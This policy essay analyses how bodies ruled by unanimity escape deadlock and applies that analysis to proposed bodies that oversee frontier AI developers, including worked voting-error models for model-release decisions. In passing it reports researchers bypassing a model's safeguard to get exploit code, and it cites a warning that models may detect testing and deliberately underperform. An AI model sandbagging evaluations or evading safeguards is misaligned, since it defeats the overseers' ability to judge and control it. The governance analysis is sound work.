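A deadlocked body can try to change its decision rule, but under unanimity the members who gain from the delay can veto the change. A designer therefore needs to put any way out of deadlock into the founding rules, before anyone knows who will want to use it. The designer can make a veto harder to use, bring in outsiders to decide, or let willing members go ahead without the rest.

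### Limits on the veto

| Repair | Procedure | Failure it addresses | Cost | A body that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of objectors | One no vote doesn't block a decision, but two or three do | A lone hold-out, or one member's mistake | A lone member who is right loses too | The American air-passenger committee, where it took three |
| Written reasons | A no vote counts only if the member explains it | Objections that have nothing to do with the text | Groups with lawyers and technical staff find it easier | The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
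| Published dissent | An objector stands aside and publishes her disagreement | False agreement | Opponents can use the dissent to attack the decision | American negotiated rulemaking committees |
| Deadline with a consequence | Someone else takes over on a set date | Repeated studies and postponements | Members who like the consequence will wait for it | The Dutch health care institute |
| Different thresholds | Only listed decisions need unanimity | Vetoes over minor matters | Members argue about which list a decision belongs on | The European Union |

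Requiring a second objector prevents many wrongful rejections if members' mistakes are independent. When each of nine members has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a care home, the share of good homes turned away falls from 61 per cent when one objector can block to 23 per cent when it takes two, and to 5 per cent when it takes three. But if only the residents' representative has noticed that a home keeps its fire exits locked, she can no longer stop it from opening unless she persuades another member.

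The rule also restrains some groups more than others. The companies have three seats on the board and can supply three objectors themselves, while a group with one seat needs allies. The exact number of objectors required can decide the outcome. The American report on areas short of medical care failed with 21 votes for and 2 against. It would have passed if blocking it had taken three objectors, but not if it had taken two.

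ISO, which publishes international technical standards, doesn't count a vote against a final draft unless the national body casting it gives technical reasons. This stops members from blocking a draft without explaining why, although a country with good engineers can usually find a technical reason for a commercial objection. The rule would be more useful if objectors were also asked what change would win their vote.

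Publishing a dissent resolves deadlock only if the objector can dissent without blocking the decision and is satisfied with having her objection published. The two experts on the shortage-area committee could have abstained without preventing consensus, but they wanted a different rule, not just a record of their views.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. Anyone can join its discussions, so it has no fixed membership to take a majority of. Its working groups decide by **rough consensus**, meaning the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some objectors still disagree. The group's chair judges when that has happened.

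In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), Pete Resnick explains how the Internet Engineering Task Force can reach decisions without unanimity. Participants sometimes hum for or against an option, which gives the chair a sense of the room's opinion without a formal vote. The chair also asks who can't live with a proposal and why. If someone identifies a flaw, the group has to fix it or give a good reason for accepting it. The chair can then declare rough consensus over the objection, and an objector who thinks the chair was wrong can appeal.

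The content of an objection matters, not how many people share it. Resnick argues that five supporters could prevail over a hundred opponents if the hundred only repeat a point that the group has already answered. One engineer who finds a security hole can also stop a proposal that everyone else likes.

Rough consensus deals well with members who object without a good reason, but it gives the chair a lot of power. It also works best when an objection has a technical answer. Engineers can often test whether a protocol fails under heavy traffic, but the care-home board can't test whether an extra nurse at night is worth £40,000 a year, because its members value safety and money differently. A chair who declares that the board has "dealt with" the residents' objection to fewer nurses would be taking the companies' side. The board could use rough consensus to decide how to measure staffing, and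 keep a vote for how much to require.

### Calling in impartial members

Germany's public health insurers pay doctors in private practice according to a national list that sets the value of each service. The national associations of doctors and of insurers negotiate the list through a valuation committee, the *Bewertungsausschuss*, and appoint three members each. The procedure comes from section 87 of Book V of the Social Code. Felix, in *Konfliktlösungsinstrumente bei dreiseitigen Verträgen und Beschlüssen der Selbstverwaltung*, a legal report for the German health ministry, describes it as the law stood in about 2017:

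1. The six members try to agree unanimously. They have to follow their associations' instructions, and the associations can recall them at any time.
2. If they fail to agree on all or part of a decision, any two members can demand that the committee be enlarged. The health ministry can also call in the enlarged committee.
3. An impartial chair and two other impartial members join. Each side names one of the two, and if the sides can't settle on a chair, they draw lots.
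4. A majority of the nine members decides. The result has the same legal force as an agreement between the two associations.

Winning takes five votes. If each side votes together and gains the support of the impartial member it named, the vote ties at four each and the chair decides. Both sides will therefore bargain with the likely chair in mind.

The enlarged committee also prevents members from blocking a decision by staying away. The original six can act only if all of them, or their deputies, attend. If a meeting of the enlarged committee fails for lack of attendance, the next one needs only more than half of the votes, as long as the chair or a deputy and another impartial member are there.

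The ministry has further powers in case this fails. It can set deadlines and object to a decision within two months. If the committee misses a deadline or doesn't fix what the ministry objected to, the ministry can set the terms itself, and the two associations then split the cost of its work. Suing the ministry doesn't suspend its decision, so neither side can use a lawsuit to keep the old fees in force.

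The best test of the design would be how often the six members fail to agree, but the statute doesn't contain that information. A dispute over fees for emergency treatment does show how enlargement can go wrong. Hospitals provide some of this treatment, so three hospital representatives joined the committee. The insurers got three more seats to keep half of the total, and the impartial group grew from three to five.

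| Members of the enlarged committee | Usual membership | With hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3 | 3 |
| Hospitals | 0 | 3 |
| Insurers | 3 | 6 |
| Impartial members | 3 | 5 |
| **Votes needed** | **5 of 9** | **9 of 17** |

The doctors and insurers together have exactly nine votes in the larger version, so they can outvote the hospitals without the support of any impartial member. The German Hospital Federation complained that they did this in late 2016, setting emergency fees against the concerns of the impartial members and leaving hospitals with large deficits. This is the losing side's account, but the rules did allow such a vote. Felix considers this outcome absurd for an arbitration procedure and recommends a separate body for disputes involving both doctors and hospitals.

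The care-home board could make the same mistake. It has three groups of three, so any two groups have six votes. If one or two impartial members join, six votes are still a majority, and the companies and local authorities can ignore both the residents and the impartial members. With three impartial members, a majority is seven of 12, and two groups need at least one impartial vote. The designer should check every possible alliance before choosing how many impartial members to add.

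### Giving the draft to someone else

In the Netherlands, patients, care providers and insurers jointly write quality standards, which describe good care for a particular condition or service. *Wie bepaalt wat goede zorg is?* (2024), an article in a Dutch health-law journal, explains that for years nobody could make sure that the parties wrote missing standards. Since 2014, the national health care institute, Zorginstituut Nederland, has had that job.

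The institute first puts a missing or outdated standard on a multi-year agenda, which it draws up with the parties, and sets a deadline. According to a government letter in the records of the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the parties are responsible for meeting the deadline, though the institute can help them. If they miss it, the institute can use what Dutch law calls *doorzettingsmacht*, the power to push a decision through. The institute's quality committee then writes the standard in consultation with the parties, and the institute decides whether to enter it in the public register.

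The legal basis is article 11g(3) of the Dutch act on health care quality, complaints and disputes, according to a memorandum in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. An older legislative text in the same source barred members of the quality committee from also being members of the institute, which kept the people who wrote a standard separate from those who approved it.

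The institute can use this power whenever a date is missed, without deciding whether members are stalling or have honest doubts. That makes the power easy to apply, but it does little to prevent dilution, since the parties can avoid a takeover by submitting a weak standard on time. The parties also lose control of the wording in a takeover. If care providers think the committee misunderstood their work, they may comply less willingly than they would with a standard they had written themselves.

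Breaking a deadlock can also shift the dispute to someone who wasn't part of it. A draft memorandum on Internetconsultatie, the Dutch government's consultation site, mentions a standard for the care of vulnerable older people that had broad political support and substantial public costs. The parties and the institute can settle what good care requires, but taxpayers have to fund much of it. A bill published in Officiële bekendmakingen proposed letting the health minister keep very expensive standards out of the register.

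Critics of the proposal, whose comments also appear in Officiële bekendmakingen, warned that parties might stop submitting standards, use them to win a bigger budget, or weaken them to keep costs down. A veto at the end of the process could therefore bring back the stalling and dilution that the takeover power was meant to prevent. The minister has a fair claim to a say over large sums of public money, but giving the parties a budget before they start writing, as the American ambulance committee had, would make more sense than rejecting their work afterwards.

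### Going ahead without the others

Members who want to do more than the unanimity rule allows can form an inner group and go ahead without the rest. *Club-in-the-Club* (Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, 2012) shows mathematically that the threat of such a group can be enough to get a reluctant member to go along.

In their model, *N* members produce something together, and each member's benefit is *N* times the lowest effort any of them makes. Making an effort of *e* reduces a member's payoff by θ*e*²/2, where θ is higher for members who find effort harder. Under unanimity, the member with the highest θ refuses to go above her ideal effort of *N*/θ, and so holds everyone else back.

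For example, suppose five care-home companies share a quality label, and families trust it only as much as they trust the worst home that carries it. The company with the highest costs has a θ of 5. Its ideal standard is 1, which gives it a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2.5, for a net gain of 2.5 points. It vetoes any stricter standard, even though a company with a θ of 2 would prefer a standard of 2.5.

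The other four now threaten to create a stricter label of their own. Two labels would confuse families, so each company that joins the new one costs everybody 0.1 points. If all four join, the reluctant company's gain falls from 2.5 points to 2.1. If it joins them at a standard of 1.4, it gets a benefit of 7 and a cost of 4.9, which also leaves it with 2.1. It will therefore accept any standard up to 1.4 to avoid the split. More generally, with λ as the harm done by each member of the inner group, the threat can raise the common standard to

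*N*/θ + √(2λ(*N* − 1)/θ)

The threat works only if the charter lets members form an inner group without unanimous approval, since otherwise the reluctant company would veto the group too. The group must also leave members who stay out worse off. If λ is zero, the reluctant company loses nothing by staying out, and the standard remains at 1.

Even then, Berglöf and colleagues find that the old arrangement can always survive, because no member company can form a group alone and each may be waiting for another to move first. A split can happen in their model, but only if the members are very unequal, with the highest θ more than *N* times the lowest, and λ isn't too large. Members outside the group then carry on at their old level and also suffer the harm from the division.

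Berglöf and colleagues use the euro as their main example. Countries had to meet limits on debt, deficits, inflation and interest rates before they could join, which was especially painful for Belgium, Greece and Italy. They argue that the fear of exclusion pushed governments into efforts they would otherwise have avoided. The case fits their model, but they chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't test the model. Greece later admitted that its deficits had been larger than it reported, so a threat of exclusion can also encourage members to fake the effort.

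Inner groups never form in the model if a simple majority sets the standard, because the strongest members are less frustrated. A supermajority rule can also prevent them if its threshold is low enough, and the threshold has to be lower when members are more unequal. The European Union moved in this direction as it grew. From 1986 it gave up unanimity on many subjects, and the 2007 reform treaty redefined the required majority as 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. The treaty also regulated how smaller groups of countries could go ahead on their own.

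An oversight body should be careful with this repair, because an inner group can bind only its own members. If four companies adopt a stricter staffing standard, residents in the fifth company's homes are no safer. The local authorities could change that by paying only for places in homes that meet the stricter standard. This would create the cost of staying out on which the model depends, without requiring the fifth company's consent.

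### Whether a fallback discourages bargaining

If members know that someone else will settle a dispute, they may not try very hard to settle it themselves. Labour economists call this the chilling effect of arbitration. Suppose the companies ask for a safety rule at 2 on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the residents ask for 8, and an arbitrator always splits the difference. The award would be 5. If the residents come down to 6, the award falls to 4. Each side does better by refusing to move, and may even open by asking for a more extreme rule than it wants.

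The usual reply is that members will bargain seriously if the fallback is unattractive to all of them. The five-member board with ideal points of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 shows how this could work. Under unanimity, a guaranteed default of 5 would stay in place. If failure instead led to a coin toss between 0 and 10, the average would still be 5, but every member could expect to end up five points from her ideal. To avoid the toss, the member at 3 would accept anything up to 8, and the member at 9 anything down to 4, so all five could agree on any rule from 4 to 8.

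Talks would sometimes fail, and a coin toss would then decide residents' safety, which nobody should allow. Final-offer arbitration is a milder version of the same idea. The arbitrator must choose one side's last proposal unchanged, so an extreme demand is risky because it makes the arbitrator more likely to choose the other side's proposal.

Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel compared several forms of arbitration in a 1992 laboratory experiment. Pairs of people bargaining over money failed to agree much less often when they would get nothing without a deal than when an arbitrator would divide the money for them. They also failed less often when the arbitrator's award was harder to predict. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration. These results support the objection, since having an arbitrator made people less willing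 to settle. They also support the part of the reply about uncertainty, but not final-offer arbitration, the most popular way of putting it into practice.

The experiment involved two parties with only their own money at stake. An oversight body can't copy the experiment's most effective treatment, because residents lose the most when a safety rule fails completely. Its realistic options are therefore different fallbacks or an open-ended stall.

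Evidence from working bodies is thinner. The government letter, in the Dutch parliament's version (Staten-Generaal, 2025), describes the takeover power as a last resort that the health care institute rarely has to use. The parties may finish on time because they dislike the alternative, but the institute may also be reluctant to take over, or may set generous deadlines. The letter gives no figures that would show which explanation is right. The rare use of the power is at least hard to reconcile with the worst version of the objection, in which members stop negotiating and leave the work to the institute.

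German law gives a more specific reason to expect parties to keep bargaining. In the regional committees of doctors and insurers, the state authority appoints the impartial members if the two sides can't agree on them. According to a legal commentary cited by Felix, this increases the pressure to agree, presumably because neither side knows whom the authority would choose. This is a lawyer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it matches the experimental finding about uncertainty.

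The dispute over German emergency fees shows when the reply fails. The hospitals had good reason to avoid the enlarged committee, but the doctors and insurers knew they could win there with nine votes, so they had little need to offer the hospitals anything. The Education Department had a similar advantage over its negotiators. A fallback that only one side fears can produce many agreements, but the other side will largely decide their terms.

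## How bodies that oversee AI developers make decisions

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. None of the main bodies that oversee these companies, or were proposed in 2026 to do so, is known to require unanimity, and most have no published decision rule. Someone designing such a body could still choose unanimity, but the evidence on how it would work has to come from other fields.

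The table includes Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts, because its decision rule is known and its rulings have bound a large technology company.

| Body | Who sits | What it can order | Threshold | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body (proposed) | Mostly independent experts, plus industry, government and open-source representatives | At first nothing; later, no US release without a pass | Not published | At first, release; later, apparently no release |
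| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Amodei's federal agency (proposed) | Government officials | Block or reverse a release | Not published | Not published |
| Board committees in the White House accord | Independent directors of each company | Repair of known problems; no stated power to stop a release | Not published | Not published |
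| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with one-year terms | Appoints directors, now a majority of Anthropic's board | Not published | Not published |
| California's Government Operations Agency | State officials | Grants and withdraws the official designation of AI auditors | No vote, because the agency decides | The auditor goes without the designation |
| California's working groups | AI company engineers, safety experts and others | Nothing; they advise the agency | Not set by the law | The agency writes the criteria anyway |
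| California's designated auditors | Each auditor's own staff | Nothing; they assess AI systems | Left to each auditor | The developer can release without an audit |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Independent members from several regions | Meta must restore or remove a post | Majority | Meta's own decision stands |

A working group that only advises can manage without a formal decision threshold. The lack of one is more serious for a body that could keep a model off the market, because nobody can tell who would have a veto.

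### One official's decision

In June 2026 one official, rather than a board, forced two frontier models off the market. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then found security flaws in a codebase and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that less capable models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight.

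Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted.

The commerce secretary could act quickly because he needed nobody else's vote. But no developer could have predicted the decision from a published standard, and that unpredictability is much of the reason the industry began asking for a formal body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. All three wanted outside testing of frontier models before public release and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones.

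Opinions differed on who should hold the power, and Amodei wanted a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, quotes his June essay at length. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A single administrator heads the aviation agency, so a close copy wouldn't need a voting threshold.

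Any new body would also have to work alongside the commerce secretary's existing power. TechCentral points out that an administration could still use export controls against a model that a standards body had approved. If the body deadlocks, the government may therefore decide the outcome, and members will bargain with that in mind.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a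 slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

His essay mentions independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but doesn't say how many of each there would be. The claim that independent members would hold a majority comes from Axios's report on the plan, which also mentions seats for industry and government and suggests winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, as experts. TechCentral considers the membership unresolved and notes that no African government would have a voice, although the board would affect which models reach African users.

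Hassabis doesn't specify a voting threshold, and the value of an independent majority depends heavily on it. Suppose the board has 11 members, six of them independent. Under majority rule, the six can pass a decision without anyone else. If a decision needs eight votes, they also need two of the other five members. If it needs all 11, a single industry representative can block it, even if independent members replace a few of the other industry representatives.

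However, the board might seldom vote on individual models. Hassabis describes a body that sets a testing protocol and updates it regularly, perhaps every three months at first. If staff run the tests and models pass or fail by a fixed standard, the board's most important votes will be on the protocol. If the board couldn't agree on new tests, the old ones would presumably stay in place, and it would keep approving models using tests that became less informative each quarter.

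The essay also doesn't say what happens if the reviewers haven't finished after 30 days. While the scheme is voluntary, the developer can release the model anyway. Once a pass is compulsory, the model would presumably have to wait, unless the rules treated silence as approval. The essay doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, either. Development would continue until somebody did, so members who opposed a slowdown would only have to prevent a decision.

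The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, was more sceptical of voluntary regimes. TechCentral reports that he thinks comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties. He also warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to be acting. His point about penalties applies mainly to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, since a developer that failed a compulsory test would lose the American market.

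### The companies' own Standards Authority

Hassabis wanted the federal government to supervise the new body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, but with no government oversight.

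Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. She writes that the new authority would set rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors, though it was still unclear how it would enforce them. She had not independently verified these details.

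The companies were still discussing whether the authority would test models itself or only write the standards, according to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper that summarised the reporting. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running the authority. Krishnan had earlier ruled out a federal regulator, telling the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

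None of these reports describes the authority's board or how it would vote. The founders could give themselves three seats and require all three to agree, or they could let outsiders outvote them. Without enforcement powers, the authority could not stop a company that lost a vote from ignoring the standard or leaving. Losing any of the three founders would badly damage the authority, so each may have something close to a veto even if the charter provides for majority voting.

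### Board committees in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers of controls. According to the National Law Review, each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess both. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

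This committee's members are directors of the company it oversees, and the signatories reserved no seats for customers, workers or the public, so it is not a multi-stakeholder body. Independent directors usually have no job at the company and no significant business with it. That helps them resist managers who want to release a profitable model despite a bad audit, but it doesn't make them representatives of anyone the model might harm.

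The accord also doesn't specify how the committee should operate, what it must do about a serious problem, or what happens if it can't reach a decision. Company board committees normally decide by majority, and the accord doesn't change that, but each company can write its own rules. If a committee of four splits evenly over an auditor's warning, one company's rules might delay the release until the directors agree while another's might let management go ahead, and both companies could say they had kept their promise to set up a committee.

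That promise is voluntary. The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and the companies don't have to publish their audits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the accord, says the Federal Trade Commission might still punish a company for breaking a public commitment. But it complains that nobody has defined "robust" controls or limited what the government may do to a company whose controls fall short.

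The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, again without a published decision rule. Cato points out that smaller developers are excluded from these meetings, although the standards may eventually govern them. The signatories contemplated turning their commitments into law over time, which would give the meetings more influence than their informal status suggests.

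In October the administration had still given no details of how the companies should carry out the accord, according to Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself*. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the outlet that the agreement was "no substitute for hard law".

### The commission California dropped

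California came closer to creating a true multi-stakeholder body for AI. As it stood in June 2026, Senate Bill 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards for auditing AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the seats:

- a business with more than 100 workers that develops or uses AI
- a similar business with fewer than 100 workers
- an academic who researches AI safety
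- civil society
- workers
- the president of the state accountancy board
- the Attorney General

The governor would have appointed the first five members for four-year terms. This is weaker representation than at Gavi, where constituencies choose their own representatives. A governor who disliked the unions' candidate could have picked a different workers' representative.

Industry would have held two of the seven seats, so under majority rule four of the other five members could have adopted a standard that both industry members opposed. A unanimity rule would have let either industry member block the standard, leaving California without one.

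Legislators amended the bill on 24 August to remove the commission and the instruction to develop state standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed both changes but still thought a separate California framework was premature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September.

The final text of California's SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of designating qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations." The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest. These auditors can charge the companies they assess market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result.

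The affected groups now advise instead of deciding. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. It can also consult unions and consumer organisations, but the law doesn't guarantee them a place in the groups. If the members disagree, the agency writes its criteria anyway. The Education Department's negotiators in Washington worked under a similar default, but the department had promised to propose whatever they all agreed on. Members of California's groups have no such promise, so they have less reason to compromise.

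The auditors cannot stop a release, and developers don't have to hire them. An audit may help a developer that is later sued over harm caused by its model, because the court can consider the audit, though it doesn't settle the case. This gives developers some reason to volunteer, probably more if they expect to pass.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the agency's criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend, with advice from national experts, whether to place auditors inside frontier developers and whether to create a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. California could leave the voting rule for its working groups vague because they only advise, but a kill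 switch would need a precise rule about who may use it and how many of them must agree.

### What Meta's Oversight Board adds

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board decides by majority. Meta has to follow its rulings on whether a post stays up, but the board's wider policy recommendations are not binding.

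Two members of the Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), describe what an AI equivalent would need in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue for independent overseers from different parts of the world, standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and openness about how the overseers reach their decisions. In practice, they want the body to control its own membership and have funding that the company can't withdraw. They also want members to serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for good cause.

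These safeguards are much stronger than the accord's. An AI company could meet its commitment under the accord with a committee whose membership and budget it controls and whose findings it never publishes. Yoshino and Lemos would require the company to respond publicly even to advice it rejects.

The Oversight Board has reportedly issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. "In part" could cover some very small changes. Still, the board shows that an outside body using majority rule can repeatedly bind a technology company, though only with a narrow kind of decision. Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing it for anyone to download.

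Yoshino and Lemos don't recommend a voting threshold for AI, but their list includes a duty to act, which would bar a body from stalling permanently. A body with this duty could use majority rule without much difficulty, but under unanimity it would also need a fallback for when its members can't agree.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its mission. The trust has been called "genuinely innovative" because the directors it appoints now form a majority of Anthropic's board. But its governing agreement isn't public, and shareholders' powers to override it are poorly understood. Outsiders therefore can't check how many trustees must agree to appoint a director, or how much shareholder opposition it would take to overrule the trustees.

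## Testing unanimity on three decisions about frontier AI

A body overseeing frontier AI developers might have to decide whether a company may release a model, whether it must stop an activity already under way, or what safety standard its models must meet. There is no record of unanimity rules in this field, so the best available test is to work out how requiring unanimity would affect each decision, and to compare the time available with the time that bodies with that rule have taken elsewhere.

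| | Permitting a release | Ordering a stop | Writing a safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The model stays unreleased | Training or use continues | The old standard stays, or there is none |
| Likely objector | Someone who would bear the harm, or a rival company | The developer, or a member who depends on it | The company that would have to change most |
| Time available | About a month | Hours or days | Months |
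| Cost of being too lenient | Harm that may be permanent if anyone can download the model | Harm that grows while members talk | Every model tested under the standard gets through |
| Cost of being too strict | Lost income and delayed benefits until a retest | Idle computers and interrupted users | Every developer pays for needless tests |

The one-month period for a release is the testing period in Hassabis's plan. The default listed for a release applies only once approval is compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, an oversight body that refuses permission is in effect trying to order a stop.

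### A nine-seat board and its mistakes

Suppose each of nine members independently objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well real overseers judge models. The example also leaves out strategic voting, which can weaken unanimity.

The calculation for safe models is the same as for the care-home board. The chance that no member objects to a dangerous model is 0.3 to the ninth power, or 0.002 per cent.

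| Objections needed to hold or stop a model | Dangerous models held | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unanimity to permit) | 99.998% | 61% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 23% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 5% |
| 5 (simple majority) | 90% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 46% | Almost none |
| 9 (unanimity to prohibit) | 4% | Almost none |

If one objection holds a release, the board catches nearly every dangerous model but passes only 39 per cent of safe ones. If all nine members must object, it stops only 4 per cent of dangerous models. Requiring three objections works much better than either, and means that a release needs seven approvals if everyone votes. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) calls this kind of rule "unanimity minus a constant" and found no definitive example of its use. The American committees on air passengers and truck drivers come close, since each allowed a fixed number of dissents.

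Someone who fears a catastrophe may still prefer a single veto. If one in ten models is dangerous and the board reviews 1,000, a single veto would hold about 504 more safe models and 0.43 more dangerous ones than the three-objection rule. The single veto is worth having only if one dangerous release does more harm than about 1,200 needless holds. That would easily be true of a model that helped someone start a pandemic, but probably not of one that gave bad tax advice.

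The board can also review a held model again. If each review takes 30 days and members judge the model afresh each time, a safe model would wait an average of 77 days for approval if one objection is enough to hold it, and 32 days if three are needed. But each review also gives a dangerous model another chance of approval, so the board should require new evidence or a changed model before it votes again.

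In one variation, the developer holds one of the nine seats and never objects to its own model. In a separate variation, all nine members make correlated errors because they rely on the same tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and deliberately underperform. Suppose the tests miss the danger in one out of five dangerous models. Each member objects to that model with probability 0.1, as if it were safe, and to each of the other four with probability 0.85, which keeps the average at 0.7.

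| Objections needed | Dangerous models held, developer has a seat | Safe models held, developer has a seat | Dangerous models held, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 57% | 92% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 4% | 81% |
| 5 | 81% | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 19% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to prohibit something is useless when the developer has a seat, because the company would have to vote against itself. The developer's seat does little damage when three objections are enough to prohibit, since the other eight members can usually provide them.

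Shared errors do more harm. When members share errors, a single veto holds 92 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 81 per cent for the three-objection rule. With one dangerous model in ten, the single veto would be worth having if a dangerous release did more than 45 times as much harm as a needless hold. But the extra protection comes almost entirely from luck. When the tests miss a danger, a single veto holds the model 61 per cent of the time, as often as it holds a safe one. The members who object haven't found the danger, and another month of the same tests won't reveal it. The board would gain more by giving different members different tests, so that they didn't all miss the same dangers.

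### The case for a veto on release

The moral argument for a veto is based on consent. A majority that releases a dangerous model imposes the risk on people who voted against it, and no payment can compensate someone who dies. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a version of this argument for governments in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They consider AI chips with a built-in processor that would refuse any computation forbidden by an agreed set of rules. In their basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign every change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a few months, and the chips lock down if nobody renews it.

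Without a way to renew the old rules, any one of these governments could halt AI development by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie note that one could see this as desirable, because AI development would then need "the consent of all major stakeholders", and the global and possibly existential risks could justify that requirement. They present this only as a possible view, and their own basic design prevents a single government from halting development by letting a majority extend the old rules.

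Consent is hard to apply because withholding a model, like releasing it, affects people who haven't agreed to it. A hospital may need a new model to find holes in its software before criminals do. If one member blocks the release, the hospital's patients bear a risk they never accepted. Rae raised the same difficulty for rights of consent in general. The argument from consent is therefore strongest when the danger is very grave and the benefits of release can wait.

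*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses a rocket launch to make a more practical case. Mission control asks every station in turn whether it is ready, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. The controller who objects doesn't have to persuade anyone. This rule is valuable when one person can see a fault that the others can't, and when the pressure to launch would make a lone doubter give in.

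But flight controllers all want the same rocket to fly safely. They answer for different systems, and none of them gains if a competitor's rocket stays on the ground. A launch team can also fix a faulty valve and try again, whereas board members may disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Rosenbacke and colleagues call their historical examples illustrations, not evidence that an arrangement would transfer to AI. They use this one to ask who inside a company can say no, and it fits that setting better than a board of rival interests.

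In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for a narrower veto to keep AI research out of weapons and abusive surveillance. It would cover the transfer and deployment of research but not inquiry or publication, and would apply only when a predefined danger appeared. Researchers could appeal. People living under surveillance would have the same decision-making power over surveillance systems as technical experts. The proposal lets affected communities block projects but also calls for collective decisions, so it supports a veto for a committee more clearly than a veto for each member.

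Sahoo and colleagues include a small model of why voluntary restraint fails. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average is *r̄*. With the paper's default values, its payoff is

0.8(1 − *r*)*r̄* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage it gains by holding back less than its rivals, the second is prestige, and the third is the cost of restraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best choice of restraint of (0.3 − 0.8*r̄*)/1.2. If everyone follows this rule, each chooses 0.15, although they would all do best at about 0.39 if they could move together.

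An enforced rule could close that gap, which is a good argument for binding oversight. It doesn't help much in deciding who should have a veto, because the model is built on the assumption that a veto enforces whatever level of restraint the rule sets. A member with a veto might want a level of 0.39 or a level of 1.

### Hold-outs, rivals and departures

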